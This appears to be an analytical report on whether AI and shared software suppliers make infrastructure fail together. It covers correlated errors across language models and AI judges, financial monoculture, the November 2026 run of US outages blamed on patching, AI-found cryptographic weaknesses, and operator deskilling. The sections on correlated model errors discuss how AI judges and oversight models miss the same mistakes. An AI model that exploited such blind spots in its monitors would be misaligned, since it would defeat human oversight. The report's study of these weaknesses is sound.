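Buying AI models from different suppliers protects against shared failures only if the models err on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Good models often agree simply because they are right, so Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

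Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated. Part of that gap is reasonable, since some applicants are weaker and every competent recruiter would pass over them.

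Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made a similar objection to the leaderboard results. Two unrelated models will fail many of the same questions because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in two sets of leaderboard answers, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake common to all the models looks like a hard question. OpenAI's models hardly seemed related until the analysis included models from other companies.

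An operator's main and backup models may make the same error because the question was hard or because both learned the same mistake. The harm is the same either way, but the remedy differs. A model with different training may avoid a learned mistake, but for a hard question the operator needs better information or a person who knows the equipment.

### Tests on current models

Many of the models in the leaderboard studies are now old, but in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. This was about two and a half times the rate Chen predicted from how often each pair of models failed together. Studies that compare models only in pairs may therefore underestimate how often a large group fails together.

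The models were also more likely to all fail on the same question when it had no answer options. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options from a set of these questions, every model failed on 10 of 79. With a list of options, some model in a large group will usually pick the right answer, perhaps by luck. A grid operator who asks why a transformer is overheating has no list of options to give the model, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together.

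AI models that check other models' work can also fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. Even a thousand judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

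The correlation was higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other questions, so the gap is approximate, and GPT-4o is an old model. A utility that consulted three models with errors this correlated about tomorrow's demand would get little more information than it would from one.

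### Do stronger models err more alike?

Shared AI models and cloud providers mostly do fail together, though how much harm this does needs qualification. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds to the evidence from Kim and colleagues. It studied 130 models and found that their mistakes became more similar as capability rose. It compared models of similar ability from different developers, so copying within one company cannot explain the result. The objection about question difficulty also applies here, because strong models get only the hard questions wrong.

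But stronger models also make fewer mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates the two effects. If two models each wrongly accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

When errors are rare, r has almost the same effect as β in the pump example. Suppose two weak models each err 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3. They both err 8.8 per cent of the time, and each catches 56 per cent of the other's errors. Two stronger models that each err 5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, both err 3.1 per cent of the time, but each catches 38 per cent of the other's errors. The stronger pair is safer overall, although the second model adds less protection. Operators might pay for a second model and then mistakenly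 cut human checks because they assume it catches as large a share of errors as it used to.

### What different models can achieve

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared errors fell only slightly, from 9.8 per cent of false claims within families to 8.9 per cent across them, and a second way of reading the models' internal activity showed no benefit. The models erred often, so many of their shared errors were due to chance. If each model erred only 1 per cent of the time, the same drop in correlation would remove about a quarter of the shared errors. Using different families may therefore help more in well-tested equipment than it did in these experiments, provided the correlation stays the same when errors are rare, which nobody has shown.

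Choosing models for variety alone can reduce accuracy. Chen found that a majority vote among three models was usually less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it. When the models were of similar quality, a mixed group did better than repeated answers from the best one, by 2.7 percentage points on average. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases, so variety need not reduce accuracy.

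In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose models that are less likely to make the same mistakes. They collected 38 models' answers to everyday prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Models whose answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This is a useful gain, but the models' errors are still far from independent.

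In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of AI models that wrote and reviewed code reduced security flaws by up to half. However, different reviewer models often missed the same types of flaw, such as unsafe redirection to other websites. An attacker who learned to exploit those types could look for them in many companies' software.

### Shared models in finance

Researchers have studied shared models most closely in finance, where similar decisions can quickly move prices. If many funds use similar models, the same news may lead them all to sell. Prices then fall, which forces indebted funds to sell more.

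Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) compared 11 features of current AI with five sources of systemic risk, such as heavy borrowing and common exposures. They wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. They judged that the difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five sources of risk, and that concentration and the use of similar models could each worsen four. These are expert judgements, and the committee did not estimate how much risk AI could add.

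Financial firms already use similar models. Cecchetti and colleagues note that four suppliers provide more than half of financial risk-management systems, and that fast automated trading has caused sudden crashes, though with limited damage so far. They add that the usual stress tests, which trace losses through banks' debts to one another, are poor at detecting a flaw that hits every bank at once. Their proposals include changing the capital and cash that banks must hold, labelling financial products that use AI, and strengthening the circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast. They also note that payments could stop if AI running a power grid or telecoms network failed.

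A later experiment suggests that shared information may matter more than a shared supplier. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that corrected a wrong price. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike in what remained, and having the same provider made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, so this is modest evidence.

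Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market. Replacing random traders with AI kept the price closer to the asset's true value. But in a market with only AI traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline when every trader received the same false commentary, which said the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The test was extreme, since each market used one model and the traders had no reason to doubt the commentary. Still, if a bank ran three different models on one news feed, the shared feed would remain an important reason they might fail together.

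Insurers could face a slower version of the problem. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* describes how a change to a shared model could prompt several insurers to revise their reserves or coverage at the same time. Several might also pay claims late if the model became unavailable. A correction to the model would also reach all of them, which is one benefit of sharing it.

### One excellent supplier or many ordinary ones

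Sharing one supplier can still be the better choice if that supplier is much more reliable. Suppose 100 water companies can either share a supplier that is down 0.1 per cent of the time, or each use a different one that is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| | One shared supplier | 100 separate suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies without service | 0.1 | 1 |
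| Time per year with ten or more companies down | About 9 hours | A few seconds |
| Most companies likely to be down together | 100 | A handful |

The average loss with a shared supplier is a tenth of that with separate suppliers, but the shared supplier causes nearly all of the very large losses. If harm rises in proportion to the number of companies affected, sharing is ten times better. But harm can rise faster than that, because a water company in trouble can often borrow tankers and engineers from its neighbours, unless they are in trouble too. If harm grows with the square of the number affected, separate suppliers are about five times better.

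Both calculations assume that the suppliers are independent of one another. If all 100 suppliers ran on one cloud region, the companies would have less reliable service most of the time and could still all lose it at once.

Theoretical work on hiring gives only limited reason to worry about the average loss from monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much employers' selfish choices can reduce overall welfare, and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk in the markets it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that a single supplier could combine the judgements of several algorithms. In its simulations, this arrangement found the best candidates, firms with separate algorithms came a close second, and a single shared algorithm did worst.

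These results apply less well to infrastructure, because a poor hire at one firm does not stop another firm from working. A supplier that combined several models could reduce shared errors, but an outage at the supplier or a government order would still remove all of them at once. For tasks where a day's delay does little harm, such as planning maintenance, a utility can reasonably choose the best supplier and accept that others will choose it too. When AI keeps water or power flowing, the risk of every operator losing service at once matters more, even if it rarely happens, so each operator needs a fallback that does not depend on the supplier.

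### What would settle the question

Evidence on outages comes from a few well-documented cases, and evidence on shared errors mostly from exam questions, simulations and hiring. We lack a count of how often different models fail together on the work that infrastructure operators give them. Several utilities could each adapt an AI tool to their own equipment, run the same historical faults through it, and publish how often all the tools got the same fault wrong. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* proposes a similar comparison for insurers, before and after each adapts a shared model to its own claims, to see how much of the dependence remains.

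Measuring a low rate of joint failure takes many cases. If two models made no joint errors across 3,000 faults, that would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that their joint error rate was below about one in a thousand. Operators also do not always know the right answer, so they cannot always tell when the models are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that a pressure is above a limit and that it is not. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In one comparison, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method could prove an error in at least 11 per cent. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum rate of shared error.

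To find out which services could fail together in an outage, operators would need to trace each one to the model, cloud region and network company it depends on, then disconnect one of these in a planned test. If a customer of both OpenAI and Anthropic had blocked Cloudflare for an hour in October 2025, it might have learned, a month before it happened, that its two suppliers could fail together.

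## Is software changing faster than it can be tested?

The CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and OpenAI outages of 2024 and 2025 all began with a routine change to software or settings. Suppliers now make such changes far more often, mainly because AI has made security flaws easy to find and each flaw needs a patch. In November 2026 email, air travel, banking and an intelligence agency's network all failed in the United States within a week. Some executives and officials blamed hurried patching, and others suspected AI-written code. The research chief of Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about failing apps and websites, thought the timing was mostly coincidence.

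### The surge in patches

Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes once a month. In late 2025 it averaged about 100 a month (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). In 2026 it issued about 900 in September (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*), a record 1,413 in October (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*) and 1,093 in November. Those three months account for about two thirds of the 5,100 or more fixes Microsoft had issued that year by then. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and repair so many flaws.

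Google also fixed 213 flaws in one November version of its Chrome browser, and Adobe fixed at least 110 across its products.

Attackers are known to use very few of these flaws. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that about 95,000 flaws had entered the public catalogue in 2026, while the US government had added only 217 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list, counted 1,363 out of 100,000, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The share is therefore between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent. Attackers were already using one of Microsoft's 1,093 November flaws, and a researcher had found that one with Anthropic's Claude.

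An operator could safely ignore most patches if it knew which flaws attackers would choose. But attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a flaw-hunting programme, wrote that AI is better at this than at finding flaws in programs whose source code is secret (quoted by Otto). Operators therefore have less time to test a released patch before somebody attacks unpatched machines.

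### What a thousand patches do to the odds

If each patch independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance that n patches cause at least one break is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Patches in a month | Chance of at least one break | Average number of breaks | Pairs of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4,950 |
| 1,093 | 66.5% | 1.1 | 596,778 |
| 1,413 | 75.7% | 1.4 | 997,578 |

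A break in any given month therefore goes from unlikely to likely, even though no single patch has become more dangerous. To keep the risk at its old level with 1,093 patches, Microsoft would have to make each one about eleven times less likely to cause a break.

The 1-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out several things. Microsoft's total of 1,093 counts flaws fixed, but the company delivers many fixes together in one update, so customers install fewer separate changes. No customer runs every product, either. Windows accounted for 726 of the November fixes and Office for 174. Many breaks would also be trivial, such as a printer that stops working.

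The calculation also treats the break rate as fixed, though hurried testing would raise it and AI tools that test patches could lower it. The calculation also ignores patches that are harmless alone but cause trouble together. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of patches, so eleven times as many patches make about 120 times as many pairs. In almost all of those pairs the two patches are unrelated, but nobody can test every pair to find the exceptions.

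### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, began to fail at 16:20 UTC on 12 November. The disruption also hit Teams and many other services, and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Downdetector received nearly 3.9 million complaints from the United States, according to Gioino's *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026), making it the largest outage on Downdetector since the Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025.

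Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on its gateway servers, which handle traffic to Exchange Online. The defect made servers freeze under heavy load. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its servers would normally have handled all three conditions together. When some servers froze, the system automatically redistributed their traffic, which probably put more strain on the rest. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) adds that failures during recovery contributed.

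Woodruff (2026) reports in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that the defect had arrived in July, in a fix for the gateways, and had run worldwide for more than three months without causing an outage. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the July update had also interacted with a newer one. He ruled out both an AI failure and a cyberattack, Silverman reports in *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*. Another week of ordinary testing in July would probably not have revealed a fault that stayed hidden through three months of real use. Of the five outages, this one comes closest to Perrow's normal accident.

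The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States at about 15:30 Eastern time on 13 November, and flights resumed at 20:15. *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (PBS News, 2026) describes it as the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page calls it a precaution. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights, though the FAA said the stop did not directly cause all of them.

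The network's ageing equipment had been receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. The FAA's early findings pointed to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

The companies involved disagree about why the flood began. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and said a recent switch from copper wire to optical fibre had made it worse. Earlier that month, the router's maker had said the device worked as the installer had configured it. The head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas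 Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, also blamed inadequate monitoring. All these explanations concern the replacement of old equipment, not AI or a security patch.

JPMorgan Chase's payments slowed on Monday 16 November. A spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and denied any cyberattack (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Other banks' customers also had delays sending money to or from Chase, some of them through the payment service Zelle. Downdetector received about 90,000 complaints about Chase, more than twice as many as for any other US bank outage that year.

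JPMorgan Chase said that customers kept access to their accounts and that transactions were back to normal by the evening, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*. Thousands of customers had reported trouble getting into their accounts. Asked about the bank disruptions, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited Chase and said that security patches can cause temporary glitches, which he compared to a sore arm after a vaccination. His answer hints that a patch set off the bug the bank mentioned in its statement, but the bank did not mention a patch.

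The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US government networks, had three days of trouble with its internal classified network that week. The NSA attributed this to "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that staff had been patching PHP, a widely used programming language, and that some systems did not "come back up" afterwards (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Several other sources told CBS News the same (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). This is the only one of the five outages that officials have clearly attributed to a security patch. It remains unclear whether AI helped find the PHP flaws.

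On Tuesday 17 November, Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store failed, and Downdetector received about 81,000 complaints. Apple blamed a faulty internal update, which may or may not have been a security fix.

### Three explanations

Brad Smith argued that AI had made flaws so easy to find that companies were patching software, often on old systems, "at a pace we have never seen before" and with less time to test. He described many of the disruptions, though not Microsoft's own, as "AI ripple effects". Senator Mark Warner also blamed a rush to patch. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing.

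The mechanism is plausible, and the NSA outage fits it. Chase and Apple might fit too, if more details emerge. The two largest outages don't fit, because a four-month-old defect brought down Microsoft's email and the FAA's contractor was replacing a router. Smith's account works better as a warning about the coming months than as an explanation of that week. It also suits a software company, because it makes faulty updates look like a side effect of fighting attackers.

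On 13 November, before Microsoft had published its findings, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused the email outage. Four days later, in *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026), he held AI partly responsible for the wider run of failures.

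The later findings give this little support. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, according to Woodruff, and the FAA's trouble began with a router installation. Microsoft's denial does not quite rule out that AI wrote the July fix, since AI writes some of the company's code. If AI did find the PHP flaws, it would also be partly responsible for the NSA's outage, but in Smith's sense. The remedy would then be faster testing of repairs, rather than the stricter review that AI-written code needs.

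Woodruff accepted Microsoft's and the FAA's accounts, and assumed that people had written, reviewed and tested everything that failed. He argued instead that if that process produces failures engineers struggle to explain, it will cope even less well with code that AI writes faster than anyone can read.

Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, described the outages as "a bit of a coincidence" and saw nothing linking them. Leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have fallen since about 2022. The site counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US complaints in a day, which happens slightly more than once a week. The week of these outages had four large ones, and in the previous year only Christmas week and one week in June had more.

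A rough calculation supports Giles. If large outages happened independently at an average of 1.1 a week, about one week in 39 would have four or more, so a cluster like November's would occur by chance once or twice a year. October also counts against the patching theory, because Microsoft issued a record number of patches that month and Giles described it as quiet. However, some organisations may have installed the October patches weeks later.

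But the long decline is weak evidence about rushed patching, because most of the surge in patches came after August 2026. Downdetector also records complaints rather than causes, and most of those complaints are about services the public uses, so a failure on the NSA's network or in a pumping station's control system would barely register. Even by its count, part of the week was unusual, because on 17 November it flagged trouble at 67 US services, the most on any day that year, compared with 16 on a typical day.

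Coincidence explains the timing of the outages reasonably well, and rushed patching explains at least one of them. At least four of the five involved a recent or earlier change to software or equipment. That alone does not show that the pace of change has become too fast, because when a working system fails, the cause is usually that something about it has changed.

### Does AI-written code fail more often?

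*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which four in five organisations said that AI code had caused them an outage. This shows that the problem is common, but not that AI code is worse than human code, since almost every organisation that writes software has probably also had an outage caused by a human programmer's mistake.

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA research group, found that teams that used more AI released software faster. Their releases were also less stable, meaning that they more often had to repair or redo them. In the previous year's survey, greater use of AI had gone with both slower and less stable delivery, so only speed had improved. These are correlations in what people reported about their own teams, and pressure to release quickly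 might lead teams both to adopt AI and to make more mistakes.

CodeRabbit (2025) compared 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. But CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and reviewers may catch many of them before release.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment by Borg and colleagues, gave more reassuring results. Programmers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Other programmers then modified the code without AI, and without knowing how the first group had worked. They found the AI-assisted code no harder to change. But the task was fairly small, and the experiment measured how easily people could maintain the code, not how often it failed in use.

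All three comparisons from 2025 involve older models, and current ones write considerably better code. AI can also review changes, and this cut security flaws in one of the experiments on shared models. But the number of failures depends on the number of changes as well as their quality. If AI doubled the number of changes and cut the failure rate of each by a quarter, failures would still rise by 50 per cent. The best evidence suggests that organisations which adopt AI without improving their testing get more unstable software. It does not show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code when both get the same checks.

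### New cryptography on a short timetable

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses will require changes to many programs at once, whereas a patch usually repairs only one. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, are not affected.

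Both companies now plan to finish their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

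A weakness in a widely used cryptographic algorithm is a common-cause fault, because it can expose products from companies that share no code, supplier or data centre. Replacing the algorithm is harder than installing a patch, because both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm before either can drop the old one. In operational technology, the cryptography may be built into a chip or into software that the manufacturer no longer maintains, so the operator may have to replace the whole device.

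In 2024 Google turned on quantum-resistant cryptography by default in its Chrome browser. The new keys are much larger than the old ones, so the browser's opening message no longer fitted into a single network packet. Some servers and firewalls could not handle a message split across two packets and dropped the connection. The new cryptography worked correctly, but it exposed old faults in equipment that nobody had tested with longer messages.

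A browser user whose connection fails can try again later, but a control centre that loses its connection to a substation may be unable to monitor part of the grid. Operators can reduce the risk by using the old and new methods together, so that the connection stays secret as long as either method is secure. They could also start with links that have a separate backup. The companies' secrecy makes it harder to decide what to replace first, although publishing the details would help attackers too. If every operator rushes to finish in the same few months, the resulting faults are more likely to appear together, when specialist engineers are already busy.

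### Patching late or patching untested

Operators who test a patch before installing it are less likely to break the system, but they leave a known flaw open while they test. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of stopping a water company's pumps, and two weeks of testing would cut this to 0.2 per cent. Waiting then lowers the risk of a failed patch by 1.8 percentage points. If an attack would do ten times as much harm as a failed patch, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack through that flaw in those two weeks is below 0.18 per cent.

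For most flaws the chance is lower than that. Attackers use only about 0.2 to 1.4 per cent of disclosed flaws against anyone, and the chance that they would use a particular one against this company within a fortnight is much smaller. The chance may be far higher when attackers are already using a flaw and it is in equipment that faces the internet. Goettl similarly advised dealing quickly with the few flaws under attack and leaving the rest to the normal schedule. He noted that 44 per cent of the flaws attackers had used in 2026 were in edge devices, which sit where a network meets the internet, or in tools for managing computers remotely.

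The US government already sets different deadlines for fixing different flaws. In November it gave federal agencies three days to fix two flaws in an email security product from Barracuda, but until the end of the month to fix the Outlook flaw that attackers were using. That week, after a researcher published more than 30 serious flaws in N-able's remote management tool, the company took its own hosted service offline and told customers to turn off their servers. Customers lost the service even though N-able had no evidence of a successful attack.

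Staged rollout makes the choice less stark. The supplier or operator installs a patch on a small group of machines, watches for faults, then extends it to larger groups. A fault that would have stopped every machine stops perhaps 1 per cent of them, and engineers can halt the rollout. CrowdStrike sent its faulty 2024 file to all its customers at once and afterwards promised staged releases. Giving selected defenders early access to AI models creates time for staged rollouts.

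The first group to receive a patch has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a patch breaks one machine in 1,000, a trial on 500 machines has a 61 per cent chance of missing the fault, and the operator would need about 3,000 machines for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A small water company with one control server cannot run such a trial, so it depends on its supplier to test the patch on other customers first. The last customers to receive the patch also stay exposed for longest, while attackers have time to study it.

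Staging also works only if a failure in one group cannot spread to the others. L3Harris had completed more than 70 per cent of the FAA's move from copper to fibre, largely without interrupting service, but problems at one or two sites spread to 17 control centres because they shared a network that could not handle the volume of messages. Limiting how many connection attempts one site could make might have contained the problem. Microsoft's July defect would have passed almost any staged rollout, because it caused no outage even when every gateway had it. For faults like that, operators need to test under unusual loads and be able to restore an earlier version quickly.

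### How to tell the explanations apart

No US agency publishes a running count of outages, so people arguing over this question rely on companies' own statements and user complaints collected by Downdetector. A useful record would give the cause of each serious outage and the last relevant change before it. It would note whether that change was a security patch, how long engineers had tested it, whether AI had found the flaw and whether AI had written the repair. To tell whether patches had become riskier or just more numerous, investigators would also need to know how many changes caused no trouble.

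Suppliers could test directly whether installing patches sooner leads to more failures. Those that release patches in stages already decide which customers go first. If they made that choice at random and published the failures in each group, researchers could compare early and late installation of the same patch. Researchers could also compare AI-written and human-written changes this way, if both went through the same review. They would need roughly 23,000 changes of each kind to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000, which a large software company could supply but a single utility could not.

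The number of large outages over the next few months will also provide some evidence. Smith expects the risk to stay high while organisations upgrade their systems, whereas Giles regards November as a blip. At the usual rate of about 1.1 large outages a week, Downdetector should record around 29 in six months, and chance alone would seldom push the total above 39. A doubling of the rate would therefore be obvious, but a rise of a quarter could easily go unnoticed.

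## Can people still take over when automation fails?

When an update or an outage stops an automatic system, the usual plan is for people to run the equipment themselves. This works only if they still know how, and AI may leave them with less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem with earlier automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits.

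### The ironies of automation

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching a screen, that operator may control the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over when something is already wrong. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn those skills.

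Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. In manually controlled plants, they often spent 15 to 30 minutes in the control room getting a feel for the process before they took over. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that understanding.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good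 way to judge those decisions, so Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and adds that new staff may never acquire the basic skills they would need to intervene. Bainbridge advised that a computer under human supervision should make decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. AI makes this remedy harder to apply, because few neural networks meet that condition.

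### What the studies of skill show

Pilots are the best-studied group. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different parts of the automation switched off.

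The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, although only two of them ever practised with all the aids off. They had the most trouble when only some of the automation was on. During aborted landings, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 12 out of 32 times when steering by hand with some aids running, but only 2 out of 32 times with the aids off.

The pilots' reasoning had suffered more. Without the computer that tracks the route, only one pilot completed all three phases with no significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three flew below the minimum altitude. The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings without telling the pilots. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but five did not check a faulty altimeter against the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Pilots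 whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not tell how much skill the pilots had lost, or why. Other studies are less reassuring about manual control. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the US certification standard on all five basic manoeuvres.

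The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. In the three months before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, when the system ran only on some days, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it.

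The doctors may not have lost skill. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and three months is a short time to forget, especially as they still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less focused. Working conditions also changed. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published objections, adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

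A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline. It compared 4,712 patients examined between 2021 and 2023 at a hospital in Yokohama where half the examination rooms had AI. Doctors maintained their detection rate in the rooms without AI, and those who had been good at detection before improved. Neither study shows what would happen to doctors who always used AI, because the doctors in both still did some examinations without it.

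AI can also stop people acquiring a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks using an unfamiliar library of Python code. Half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, and the AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which people who supervise AI have to do.

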